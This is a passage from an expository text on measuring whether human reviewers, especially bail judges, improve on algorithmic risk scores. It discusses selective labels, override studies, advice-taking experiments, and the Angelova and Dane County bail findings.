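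Randomizing by judge or courthouse reduces that problem, but a precise result requires many judges or courthouses. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) distinguishes these designs and examines whether each study measured how effects change as people make more decisions with an algorithm. A trial that ends after a few weeks may measure only how judges react to an unfamiliar algorithm.

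#### Comparing lenient and strict reviewers

Many courts assign cases by rota, so judges on the same shift see similar defendants. Suppose a second judge receives 1,000 cases comparable to the first judge's. She releases 785 of the 800 people with the lowest scores, and 126 of them fail. Only 15 outcomes are missing, so following the score and releasing all 800 would give a failure rate between 15.8% and 17.6%. The first judge's rate was 18%, above that whole range, which suggests that her overrides did harm. With only 800 people, though, chance could easily move a failure rate by two points, so a real study would need far more cases.

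Often no judge releases nearly everyone with a low score. The analyst can then plot each judge's failure rate against her release rate and extend the line to full release, as Angelova and colleagues do. If judges who release 90% of low-scoring defendants see 15% of them fail, and judges who release 95% see 16% fail, the line reaches 17% at full release. But the last few percent may differ from the rest, because even lenient judges detain them. If every judge detains a certain type of defendant, there are no outcomes to learn from. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that an algorithm can then only extrapolate, and may be wrong.

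The method also depends on the rota giving each judge a similar mix of cases. If senior judges receive the most serious cases, their failure rates reflect the cases as well as their skill. Analysts check for this by comparing recorded facts, such as age and prior arrests, across judges who work the same shifts. Even if the cases are similar, judges may affect outcomes in ways other than releasing people. A lenient judge who also orders drug treatment may see fewer failures than if releases had followed the score alone.

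Some versions of the method assume that a lenient judge would release everyone a strict judge would. This is false if judges differ in skill, because they then disagree about who is dangerous as well as how many people to release. Angelova and colleagues' extrapolation does not need this assumption.

#### Using cut-offs

Defendants with 29 and 30 points on a scale may be almost equally risky, yet a cut-off at 30 gives them opposite recommendations. Comparing defendants just above and just below the cut-off therefore shows how much the recommendation itself changes decisions. Suppose judges release 70 of every 100 defendants just above the cut-off, with 14 failures, and 84 of every 100 just below it, with 17 failures. The recommendation to release has then produced 14 extra releases and 3 extra failures, a failure rate of 21% among people whom judges would otherwise have detained.

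This works only if nothing else changes at the cut-off. It fails if staff adjust their answers on the form to get the recommendation they want, or if cases above the cut-off also need a supervisor's signature. The 21% applies only to borderline cases and is weak evidence about the value of overriding a very high or very low score.

#### Using errors in the displayed score

Software sometimes shows reviewers the wrong score, as it did for a time in Allegheny County. An analyst who later calculates the correct score can see whether reviewers followed the displayed score regardless or departed from it more often when it was wrong. This comparison is good evidence if the errors were unrelated to the cases. It is weaker if the fault mainly affected people with incomplete records, or if staff noticed the problem and stopped trusting the tool.

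Researchers can also vary the score deliberately. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment in selective college admissions to test whether arbitrary differences in the displayed score changed decisions. Application readers whose decisions don't change are judging independently, but they may still be judging poorly.

#### Limiting how different the missing people can be

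An analyst with none of these advantages can only calculate best and worst cases, and the range between them can be too wide to be useful. In Angelova and colleagues' data, simple bounds were consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

A further assumption can narrow the range. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops methods for evaluating an algorithm when decisions depended on facts missing from the data. In the release example, an analyst might assume that the 60 low-scoring people whom the judge detained would have failed at between one and two times the 14.9% rate of those she released. The score's failure rate would then be between 14.9% and 16%, and the judge would have done worse than the score.

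"Two times" is a guess about the judge's private information, so it is better to report the multiple at which the conclusion would change. Here that multiple is 3.8, since 57% of the 60 would have had to fail for the judge to break even. Someone who knows the court can then review her reasons for detaining those 60 people and decide whether 3.8 is believable.

### When reviewers have other aims

All these comparisons are based only on failures, but reviewers may also care about other outcomes. A judge may release a high-scoring mother because jail would leave her children without care, or detain a low-scoring man because any new offense would probably be violent. The judge may have estimated both risks correctly, but an analyst who counts only failures will see the first decision as an error and the second as too cautious. Economists call this omitted-payoff bias, because the analysis leaves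 out something the decision-maker values.

Researchers can repeat the analysis with several outcomes, such as missed hearings, any new arrest and violent arrests. A judge who does badly on all of them is harder to defend. Researchers can also study a setting where the law permits only one aim. Angelova and colleagues chose a court that tells its judges to consider only the risk of pretrial misconduct, although the judges may still have other concerns.

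Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, ask instead whether any reasonable set of aims could explain a judge's decisions. Their test allows the judge to have any private information and to care about a few recorded facts for their own sake, such as the defendant's age or the seriousness of the charge. Every other recorded fact may matter only because it changes her estimate of the risk that the defendant will miss court.

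Suppose a judge is deciding whether to release defendants of the same age group and race. She releases some from a risk band in which 40% of those released miss court. She detains others from a second band, of whom at most 25% would have missed court, based on the results of more lenient judges. If she had detained some of the first group and released the same number of the second, fewer people would have missed court with the same number in jail. She can't justify both decisions however she weighs missed hearings against unnecessary detention, so she must be misjudging the risk.

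Rambachan and Ludwig applied the test to the 25 busiest judges in New York City data from 2008 to 2013. Kleinberg and colleagues had earlier used the same data to compare judges with an algorithm. At least 20% of the judges failed the test. Their main mistake was treating low-risk and high-risk defendants too similarly.

The result depends on which facts the analyst allows a judge to care about directly. If the list includes every fact, any pattern of decisions can be justified, so the test can never detect a mistake. But if the list is too short, the test may count a legitimate aim as a mistake. For example, having small children might make a defendant more likely to miss a hearing and also make detaining him more harmful. Rambachan and Ludwig therefore repeated the test with several lists and reached similar conclusions.

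### Testing for knowledge that the score lacks

A reviewer may be less accurate than the score and still know something useful. She might have good information that the score lacks but use the recorded facts inconsistently. Anyone comparing error rates would then see reason to remove her, when it might be better to find another use for what she knows.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, offer a test for this. If a reviewer adds nothing to the algorithm's inputs, then among people with identical inputs her decisions should be unrelated to what happens later. In symbols, the hypothesis to reject is Y ⊥ Ŷ | X, where Y is the outcome, Ŷ the reviewer's prediction or decision, and X the recorded inputs. The procedure is short:

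1. Pair up cases with the same inputs, or nearly the same.
2. Count the reviewer's errors across all the pairs.
3. For each pair, flip a coin to decide whether to swap the two decisions, then count the errors again.
4. Repeat the swapping many times, and see how often the shuffled decisions do at least as well as the real ones.

If shuffled decisions almost never do as well, the reviewer was telling apart people who looked identical to the algorithm.

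Alur and colleagues tested this on 3,617 emergency-room patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors had to decide which patients to admit. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score uses nine facts, such as blood pressure and hemoglobin, to estimate who will need treatment. Admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have been more accurate than the doctors' decisions (60% correct against 55%), but would have caught slightly fewer of the patients who needed hospital care (98% against 99%).

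The test, however, indicated that the doctors knew something the nine inputs did not contain. In 44 of 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, the doctors had admitted only one patient and only one turned out to need hospital care. They had admitted the right one in 42 of those pairs, whereas guessing would have produced about 22. They may have learned more by talking to patients. For instance, the score does not include whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely.

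Only 44 of the 1,000 pairs were informative, so a small agency may learn nothing from the test. Among the 100 closest pairs, only 6 were informative, and the doctors were right in 5 of them, which was too few to rule out luck. Matching on every input tests for private information, whereas matching on the score alone would also credit a reviewer who made better use of the recorded facts.

A more serious difficulty is that decisions can affect outcomes, and Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address this. They counted a patient as needing hospital care if he had an urgent procedure there, died within 30 days, or went home and was readmitted within 30 days. A patient whom doctors admitted could have a procedure that an identical patient sent home never received. If the second patient recovered anyway, the doctors would appear to have shown foresight, even though the outcomes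 differed only because they treated one patient and not the other. This may explain some of the 42 pairs, but the result is so lopsided that it probably does not explain most of them.

The difficulty is much worse in a bail court, because detention prevents the outcome. Pairing a released defendant with a detained one is useless, since only the released defendant had the chance to fail. A court could instead ask judges to write down each defendant's probability of failing before they decide, then run the test on pairs of released defendants with the same inputs. If the defendant a judge considered riskier fails more often, the judge knows something the score doesn't capture, at least about the people she is willing to release.

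## What people do with scores in experiments

In most experiments, people give risk scores too little weight. Seeing a score improves their predictions, but they would usually do better by simply adopting it. When they have useful information that the score doesn't reflect, the same habits can lead them to give the score too much weight. Researchers can measure this because they choose cases with known outcomes and can record participants' judgments before showing them the score, which courts and agencies rarely do.

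### Predicting without a score

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, tested whether people without legal training could match COMPAS. They recruited 400 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and used 1,000 defendants from the Broward County data. Each worker read short descriptions of 50 defendants, listing each one's sex, age, current charge and prior offenses, and predicted whether each would commit another crime within two years. The workers were right 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A majority vote of the 20 workers who judged each defendant was as accurate as COMPAS.

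A formula with only two inputs also nearly matched COMPAS, so the descriptions may have contained little else of use. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) later gave the same descriptions to three language models from that year, which came within about two percentage points of COMPAS on average. Since such different predictors performed about equally well, their accuracy was probably limited by the facts in the descriptions.

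The design also made the task easier than a courtroom would. Participants learned after each prediction whether they had been right, and the descriptions were short and contained only relevant facts. Because 48% of the defendants reoffended, anyone who expected about half to reoffend was close to the truth. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) varied the feedback, the number of facts and the base rate in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, using 645 participants and four sets of cases. The table shows the share of correct predictions in the two sets from Broward County.

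| | Any rearrest (48% of defendants) | Violent rearrest (11%) |
|---|---|---|
| People with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| People without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Predicting that nobody will be rearrested | 52% | 89% |

The first column reproduces the original result. In the second, participants without feedback did far worse than they would have by predicting that nobody would be rearrested. They overestimated the risk even though the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare rearrest was. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how common an outcome is in the whole group. Feedback corrected much of it because participants could see how seldom rearrest occurred. Judges don't get this help because they learn outcomes months later, if at all.

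In the other two sets, Lin and colleagues gave some participants ten extra facts about each defendant, such as education, employment and substance use. The extra facts hardly helped participants, but they helped a statistical model rank defendants better. In one set, 9% of defendants returned to prison. The half that participants rated riskiest included 58% of those who returned, compared with 50% for a random half. The model's riskiest half included 80%, and an established tool's included 74%. The gap was smaller in the second set, with 57% for participants, 66% for the model and 62% for the tool. Scientific American reported that researchers from the earlier study disputed Lin and colleagues' results.

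Professionals, too, may make little use of extra facts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment on bail in which a rule with only two factors best explained the decisions of 75.5% of the participating judges.

### Predicting with a score

Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, recruited 103 Americans through Prolific, another online marketplace. Most had served on a jury. Each participant read 50 Broward County cases and predicted, yes or no, whether the defendant would reoffend within two years. Participants then saw a computer program's prediction and could change their answer. The researchers told them the program was right 68% of the time.

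Participants changed 390 of their 5,150 predictions, or 7.6%, and their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%. The 7.6% understates the influence of the program's advice, because participants already agreed with it 72% of the time. In the 1,458 cases where they disagreed, they switched to the program's answer 340 times, or 23%.

Participants still followed the program far too rarely. If the program was right in 68% of all these cases, it must have been right in about 64% of the disagreements. Participants had only a short list of recorded facts and no private information, so they had little basis for identifying the 36% it got wrong. They would have done best to follow the program almost every time.

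The direction of the advice also mattered. Participants changed 260 answers to "will not reoffend" and 130 to "will reoffend", and Grgić-Hlača and colleagues concluded that predictions of no reoffending had the stronger effect. But participants had disagreed with those predictions much more often, 1,149 times against 309. By the paper's counts, they switched to match the advice in at most 23% of disagreements when it predicted no reoffending, and in at least 26% when it predicted reoffending. These rates are more relevant than the totals to whether a score will persuade strict reviewers to release more people.

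Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. On Mechanical Turk, 1,156 people estimated the risk that defendants would be rearrested or miss court, and 732 estimated the risk that borrowers would default. Each participant judged 40 cases and earned a bonus based on

points = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

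where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. An estimate of 30% earns 0.91 if the defendant stays out of trouble and 0.51 if he does not.

The next table compares the two experiments. The last column shows how much of the gap between unaided people and the score closed when participants saw the score.

| Experiment | People alone | People with the score | Score alone | Share of gap closed |
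|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, reoffending (share correct) | 60.2% | 61.6% | 68% | 18% |
| Green and Chen, defendants (average points) | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.803 | 46% |
| Green and Chen, borrowers (average points) | 0.757 | 0.802 | 0.823 | 68% |

Some of the difference between the rows comes from the form of the answer. A participant whose private estimate falls from 70% to 55% has moved a long way toward a low score, but would still answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question.

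The middle row is less impressive than it looks. Answering 50% every time earns exactly 0.75 points, so people who judged defendants without a score gained nothing from reading the cases. About 32% of the defendants in the sample failed, and answering 30% for all of them would have averaged 0.78, slightly more than the participants who saw the score. As in Lin and colleagues' experiment, participants seem to have done poorly largely because they misjudged how common failure was.

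Green and Chen also asked participants how confident they were and how accurate they thought the score was. Confident participants did no better than others in any condition, and they did worse in two of the loan conditions. Each participant saw a different set of 40 cases, so the score performed better for some than for others, but participants for whom it performed better did not rate it more highly. People who can't judge their own accuracy or the score's have no sound way to decide how much weight to give each.

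Participants also did not rely more on the score in cases where it was closer to the outcome. This is weaker evidence against them, because a sound judgment can look wrong by chance when it is compared with a single outcome. But in three of the ten conditions, people relied on the score less when it did better, which is harder to explain by chance. Reliance also varied by the defendant's race. When the score was higher than the estimates of people who had not seen it, participants moved 50% of the way toward it for Black defendants and 12% of the way for white defendants.

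Feedback helped in Lin and colleagues' experiment but did harm in Green and Chen's. Green and Chen told one group the outcome after every case, and that group averaged 0.751 for defendants, no better than participants who saw no score. After the first case, the group began to answer 0% or 100% more often, apparently because every outcome they saw was a yes or no. Lin and colleagues counted only whether an estimate fell on the right side of 50%, so a more extreme estimate on the same side did not count against their participants. An agency that tells reviewers the outcome of each case may therefore make them overconfident unless it groups the outcomes, for example by reporting that 30 of the last 100 people with a given score failed.

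In all three rows of the table, people with the score did better than people alone and worse than the score alone. This order is also common outside risk scoring. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came in tasks that involved making a decision. Combinations did better than either alone where people were more accurate than the AI to begin with. Risk scores are usually more accurate than people, so a reviewer who has only the information the tool uses will probably make its predictions worse.

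### The same weight in every case

A reviewer with private information ought to do better if she departs from the score only when that information justifies it. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, found that people tend instead to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using similar weights whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't.

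Suppose a reviewer always gives the score 60% of the weight and her own estimate 40%. In a routine case, she has no private information, only a hunch that the score is too high. In another case, she has learned that the missed hearings on the defendant's record belong to a different man with the same name. Her estimate in that case already accounts for everything else in the file.

| | Routine case | Case with private information |
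|---|---|---|
| Score | 40% | 40% |
| Reviewer's own estimate | 20% | 10% |
| Estimate the evidence supports | 40% | 10% |
| Her final estimate | 32% | 28% |
| Error | 8 points too low | 18 points too high |

She has given the score too little weight in the routine case and too much in the other. If six cases in ten are routine, the correct weight is 1 in those six and 0 in the other four, which averages 0.6. She uses 0.6 in every case, so she is wrong each time, but an audit of her average weight of advice would not detect the error.

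Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this in an online experiment in which participants saw an algorithm's predictions while predicting demand for 20 products. Constant weighting, which means giving the algorithm's prediction the same weight every time, raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In two further experiments, changes to what participants saw or how they used it cut the error by 25% and 34%, so participants had useful knowledge but had been combining it badly with the algorithm's predictions. Predicting product demand is very different from predicting rearrest, and a sales forecaster can see the result of every forecast. But the same habit could arise with risk scores, because splitting the difference is easy and feels fair to both sides.

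The weight is only roughly constant. People respond more to advice when they receive it less often, according to *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022). In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants made 32 forecasts each with advice from AI systems or a human expert. The human expert's advice had a weight of 0.55 when all the rounds were pooled, and 0.44 when each participant's weight was averaged. Pooling gives more influence to rounds where the adviser and participant were far apart, so participants may have moved proportionally further when the disagreement was large. That would be a mistake for a reviewer whose estimate is far from the score because she has learned something decisive.

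### Aversion and appreciation

Two well-known papers seem to disagree about whether people like taking advice from algorithms. In *Algorithm aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had participants make forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and choose whether their pay would depend on an algorithm's forecasts or a person's, often their own. Participants who had seen the algorithm make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, chose it less often than those who had not, even when they had seen it outperform the human forecaster.

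In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked people for a numerical estimate, gave them advice and let them revise the estimate. Participants moved further toward the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than from other people, though they knew nothing about how the algorithm worked.

Participants in the two experiments faced different choices. Logg and colleagues' participants compared an algorithm with a stranger, and their preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was their own judgment. Most of them had not seen the algorithm fail. They could also move their estimates part of the way toward the algorithm's, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had to make an all-or-nothing choice. *Overcoming algorithm aversion*, a follow-up by Dietvorst's team, found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts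 even slightly.

People who see an algorithm make errors do not always become averse to it. Logg and colleagues cite older work in which people kept preferring a computer's advice after it had erred. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues told some participants the outcome after each case and gave some of them mostly bad advice early on. Neither step changed how often people followed the program, though with only 20 participants in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Expectations may matter more than the number of errors. A German survey, *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms*, found that people think algorithms for credit scoring and recidivism make fewer mistakes than they do, and would accept even fewer than they think occur. A reviewer who believes this is likely to be disappointed by a tool with an AUC of 0.70.

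A judge's position resembles both experiments in some ways. She can depart from the score as much as she likes, which should make it more acceptable to her. But the alternative to the score is her own judgment, and because of selective labels she learns of the score's errors only when someone with a low score reoffends after release.

Aversion and appreciation are also the wrong measures for judging review, because both compare an algorithm with another adviser. Someone may trust an algorithm more than a colleague and still give it too little weight, as most of the participants described here probably would.

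### How scores affect later judgments

Seeing many scores changes how people judge the next case, even before they see its score. One of Green and Chen's groups estimated each defendant's risk unaided, then saw the score and revised their estimate. Their first estimates averaged 0.772 for accuracy, against 0.750 for people who never saw a score, and improved over the 40 cases because the group had learned something about defendants in general from the scores.

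People can learn the wrong lesson from a skewed tool. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people in the United Kingdom to decide whether each of 120 invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Participants used one AI model for half of the patients and another for the rest. The researchers had trained one model on equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other mostly on dengue cases, which made it diagnose dengue too often. They chose the patients so that each model was right exactly half the time.

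Participants seemed to notice the skew. When their first answer was wrong and the model was right, they switched to its answer 55% of the time with the balanced model but only 12% with the skewed one. When their first answer was right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer 75% of the time with the skewed model and 58% with the balanced one. The skewed model's advice still pushed them toward dengue, and over the trials they chose dengue more often even before seeing the advice. With the balanced model, dengue diagnoses became less common.

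von Felten and colleagues interpret the drift as an AI bias reinforcing people's own base-rate neglect. The design leaves some doubt about this. The instructions described dengue as very rare, but it was common among the invented patients. A participant who took the instructions seriously and refused to diagnose dengue would therefore have rejected some correct advice, and the measure would have counted that as under-reliance. The drift in first answers is harder to dismiss, since it moved participants away from what the researchers had told them.

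As an agency's reviewer gains experience with the tool, her first estimate therefore becomes less independent of the score, even if she always writes it down before seeing the score. Her errors will come to resemble the tool's, so her estimate will deserve less weight. Her growing agreement with the tool should not, on its own, reassure anyone that either is right.

### Experts and real stakes

Nearly all these participants were lay people who worked through dozens of cases in one sitting for a few dollars. *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) compared 393 lay online workers with 25 data scientists and 29 domain experts. Participants used 23 recorded facts to predict whether a released prisoner would return to prison for a violent offense within two years. Most of the domain experts were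 professionals in criminology, psychology or social work, including some who used the real risk-assessment instrument in their jobs.

In a study by Portela and colleagues, domain experts revised their predictions in 37% of cases after seeing the algorithm's, online workers in 26% and data scientists in 13%. The domain experts and data scientists made better first predictions than the online workers, by 0.02 to 0.09 on the AUC scale, and seeing the algorithm's prediction raised their AUC by a further 0.01 to 0.09 on average. Expertise therefore did not make people unwilling to revise their predictions. By contrast, Logg and colleagues found that professional forecasters used algorithmic advice less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. Neither result establishes how judges behave. The Portela study also had few experts, each of whom judged only 11 cases, and many of the differences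 in accuracy could be due to chance.

Some weaknesses probably carry over to professional judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list base-rate neglect among the errors that experiments have found in them. It is less clear that judges would under-weight a score as much as Green and Chen's participants did, because those participants apparently did not know how often defendants fail, and a judge may know this for her own court.

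Experimenters use payments as a substitute for the responsibility officials bear, though a poor one. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues paid some participants for correct predictions and others for avoiding one kind of error. Neither payment made them more responsive to an algorithm's advice, but paying people to follow the advice did. A judge's incentives are closer to those of people paid to follow the advice, since she may expect blame for releasing someone against a recommendation. Experiments without such blame could easily understate how much weight officials give to a high score.

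Most of these experiments also leave out the main reason for having a reviewer, who may know something the algorithm was not given. Participants get nearly the same facts as the algorithm, so they have little to add and any departure from the score is likely to be a mistake. Green and Chen could use only defendants whom judges had released, which excluded anyone a judge might have detained for a good reason missing from the file. The experiments are therefore good evidence about how people handle a score when they have no extra information, but poor evidence about whether an informed official's overrides help. Participants also have an advantage over real judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that participants read only consistent and relevant facts, while judges also face police reports, victims' statements and other material that can mislead them.

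Professionals can also depart from a score by adjusting the items that produce it, which no experiment of this kind can detect. Staff who used the real instrument told Portela and colleagues in focus groups that they sometimes raised one item on the form and lowered another until the total matched what they thought the prisoner deserved, in which case the records would show them fully agreeing with the algorithm.

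## Judges who can override a score

In one American city, nine in ten judges did worse by overriding a risk score than they would have by following it. The rest did better than the score, so at least a few judges seem to have useful private information that experiments leave out. Evidence from other courts is more limited and more mixed, partly because researchers asked different questions.

### Judges who decide alone

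The first large studies compared an algorithm with judges who did not have its scores. Kleinberg and colleagues used New York City bail records to simulate letting an algorithm decide. According to Albright's summary, the city could have jailed 42% fewer people with no change in crime. Using the same records, Rambachan and Ludwig found that at least 20% of the busiest judges misjudged risk. That figure is a minimum and does not contradict the simulation's result.

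Parole boards may have similar room for improvement. *An algorithmic assessment of parole decisions* estimates that New York's board could have more than doubled its release rate without raising the arrest rate, while eliminating racial disparities in release. The researchers checked their algorithm partly on people the board had refused and the state later released when their sentences ended. This gave them some of the outcomes that are usually missing because of selective labels, although those people were older by then and may have become less likely to offend.

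All these gains are simulated, and they assume that officials would follow the algorithm every time. Real judges can override it.

### Sixty-two bail judges

Angelova and colleagues studied a large mid-Atlantic city that introduced a pretrial risk score in the mid-2000s. Their data cover 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge saw a recommendation and two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The recommendation was to detain only if the new-arrest score was 6, as it was in about 16% of cases.

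Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. They released 83% of defendants, and the algorithm would have released about 84%, so the overrides mainly changed which defendants were released.

On average, the judges' overrides increased misconduct, which Angelova and colleagues define as a missed hearing or a new arrest. The misconduct rate among released defendants was 15.9%, which was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. Overrides therefore accounted for roughly one case of misconduct in seven. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, and that 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random.

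The last figure is the least certain. Its margin of error runs from about 42% to 97%, and it depends on what would have happened if the court had released everyone. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have failed, which is lower than the 15.9% among those the judges released. If both figures are right, only about 9% of the detained defendants would have failed, so the judges detained people who were, on average, safer than those they released.

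Nobody observed what the detained defendants would have done if released. The 14.7% failure rate under full release is extrapolated from the pattern among lenient judges, and an error of one percentage point in it would change the 9% estimate for detained defendants by about six points. Another method of extrapolation gave 13.5%, which would imply that only about 2% of detained defendants would have failed. That is hard to believe, so the "worse than random" finding deserves some caution.

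The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is more secure, because at the lower risk scores at least one judge usually released everyone, so the researchers had few outcomes to guess. When they extended the pattern only as far as the most lenient judge and calculated best and worst cases for the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

Other aims among the judges don't explain the result either. The result was similar when the researchers counted only missed hearings, only new arrests or only violent arrests. When they weighted each offense by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

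The differences between judges also lasted, which luck alone would not explain. A judge whose early cases suggested a misconduct rate one point above the algorithm's had, on average, a rate 0.69 points above it in her later cases. But the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify reliably who belonged to the 10%.

### What the better judges did differently

To find out what separated good judges from bad ones, Angelova and colleagues divided them into two groups. They put a judge in the weaker group if there was at least a 90% chance that she did worse than the algorithm, and in the stronger group otherwise. The stronger group is therefore larger than the 10% of judges who beat the algorithm. Judges in the weaker group raised the misconduct rate by 3.5 points on average, while those in the stronger group lowered it by 1.5.

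Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar scores and records. For example, both were 13 to 15 points less likely to release defendants on probation or parole than others with the same score. A supervisor could not have distinguished the groups by their override rates or by the recorded facts of the cases they overrode.

The stronger and weaker judges differed in how they used everything else. The researchers trained a model to imitate each group's release decisions from the recorded facts alone, then estimated how well it would have done in the judges' place. The stronger judges did better than their model, which suggests that they had useful information that wasn't in the record. The weaker judges did worse than theirs. Their usual habits put them 0.7 points behind the algorithm, and departing from those habits put them another 2.8 points behind,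 so they would have gained more from being consistent than from learning better rules.

Some of the weaker judges' mistakes involved information in the report that every judge received. The report included facts that the algorithm did not use, such as the defendant's address and any concerns noted by a pretrial officer. Weaker judges were less willing than stronger ones to release people who had no phone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct very well. They were more willing to release people with an aggravating factor, such as a perceived threat to others, even though this did predict misconduct.

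It is less clear what the stronger judges knew. Adding the extra facts from the report to the researchers' model explained almost none of these judges' advantage. The defendant's demeanor probably doesn't explain it either, because judges generally decided from the report before the hearing. Hearings usually took less than five minutes, by video, and the judge typically asked the defendant nothing. A court that hears real argument from defense lawyers would give judges more chances to learn something useful, but also more irrelevant information to ignore.

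A survey of 28 of the judges offers a few clues to how the stronger ones work. They reported giving more weight to mental health, substance use and financial resources when deciding whether to set money bail, and less to race and other demographic factors. They also ordered pretrial supervision 12.8 percentage points more often than weaker judges and drug or alcohol conditions 9.3 points more often, and set money bail 9.9 points less often.

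If supervision or treatment prevents misconduct, these judges may have succeeded by choosing the right conditions for the people they released, rather than by knowing when to override the score. The study treats each decision as either release or detain, so it cannot fully separate the two skills.

#### Reactions to a shocking case

Angelova and colleagues also examined judges' release decisions after they heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another very serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Such a case provides almost no information about the next defendant, and usually a different judge had released the person. Yet release rates fell by 5.4 percentage points over the judge's next four shifts before returning to normal. The misconduct rate among those released hardly changed.

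The weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 points, while the stronger judges' rate barely moved. The difference between the groups is large but just short of statistical significance. The effect differed more by race, with release rates falling by 10 points for non-white defendants and by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points for white defendants.

#### Background and race

The researchers found that experience, gender, race, political affiliation, a law degree and work as a prosecutor did not predict a judge's performance. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group. This is weak grounds for excluding them, because the margin of error is wide and testing eight characteristics at the usual 5% significance level has about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one false positive.

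Among white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to fail, about a third of the judges produced smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm would have. The other judges produced gaps at least as large as the algorithm's. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to have smaller gaps, so accuracy and racial fairness did not conflict in this court. Even these judges did not eliminate the gap.

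### A randomized trial in Dane County

Researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, ran the first randomized trial of the PSA. At a defendant's first hearing there, the judge decides whether to release them on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to set cash bail. The judge saw the PSA's scores and recommendation in a randomly selected set of cases. Imai and colleagues published an early analysis in 2023, and Ben-Michael and colleagues later analyzed 1,891 first-arrest cases. The same judge decided all of these cases, some with the PSA and some without. These interim data cover about 40% of the cases enrolled.

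The judge departed from the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases, usually to be more lenient. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points but did not detectably improve the judge's decisions, as measured by which defendants were arrested again. A trial of this size could miss a modest benefit. By a rough calculation, the share of mistaken decisions would have to change by several percentage points to be distinguishable from chance.

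Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for a rule for when to show the judge a recommendation. The best one they found would show it only for defendants with fairly high scores and a warning flag for violence. It would reduce the rate of mistaken decisions by just one percentage point compared with never showing the PSA.

Automatically following the PSA's recommendations would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge's own decisions did. The researchers gave the same facts to Llama 3, a language model that is now well out of date, and it too was harsher than the judge.

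Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the PSA alone is less accurate than the judge, which somewhat overstates their results. Overall, the judge did clearly better only if needless cash bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing a person who is then arrested again. In the estimates that Chouldechova cites, a mistaken release is instead at least 2.6 times as bad as a needless detention. Under those values, the trial does not show whether the judge or the PSA did better. The evidence against the PSA is stronger for non-white arrestees, for whom it made more mistakes than the judge even when both kinds of mistake counted equally.

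### Why both studies can be right

Angelova and colleagues found that most judges do worse than a score, but the Dane County researchers found a judge who seemed to do better. Differences between the studies could easily explain both results.

| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 62 | 1 |
| Decision | Release or detain | Signature bond or cash bail |
| Cut-off used for the score alone | Moved to match each judge's release rate | The county's own, which was harsher than the judge |
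| Main finding about the score alone | Fewer failures among the same number of people released | More needless cash bail |
| Did some cases have no score? | No | Yes, chosen at random |

The cut-off probably matters most. A harsh cut-off leads to needless cash bail even if the score ranks people perfectly. About 25% of the defendants in the Dane County data were arrested again, so if a cut-off led to cash bail for 40% of defendants, at least 15 in every 100 would face it needlessly. Angelova and colleagues removed this problem by moving the cut-off, so their result reflects how well the algorithm ranks people, while the Dane County result also reflects how harsh officials had made the recommendations.

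The Dane County judge may also have been unusually good. If one judge in ten can beat a score, a trial with a single judge could happen to include one of them. A county choosing a tool would want to compare the tool's recommendations with its judges' current decisions, because a well-designed score with a badly chosen cut-off could still make decisions worse.

### Recommendations as cover against blame

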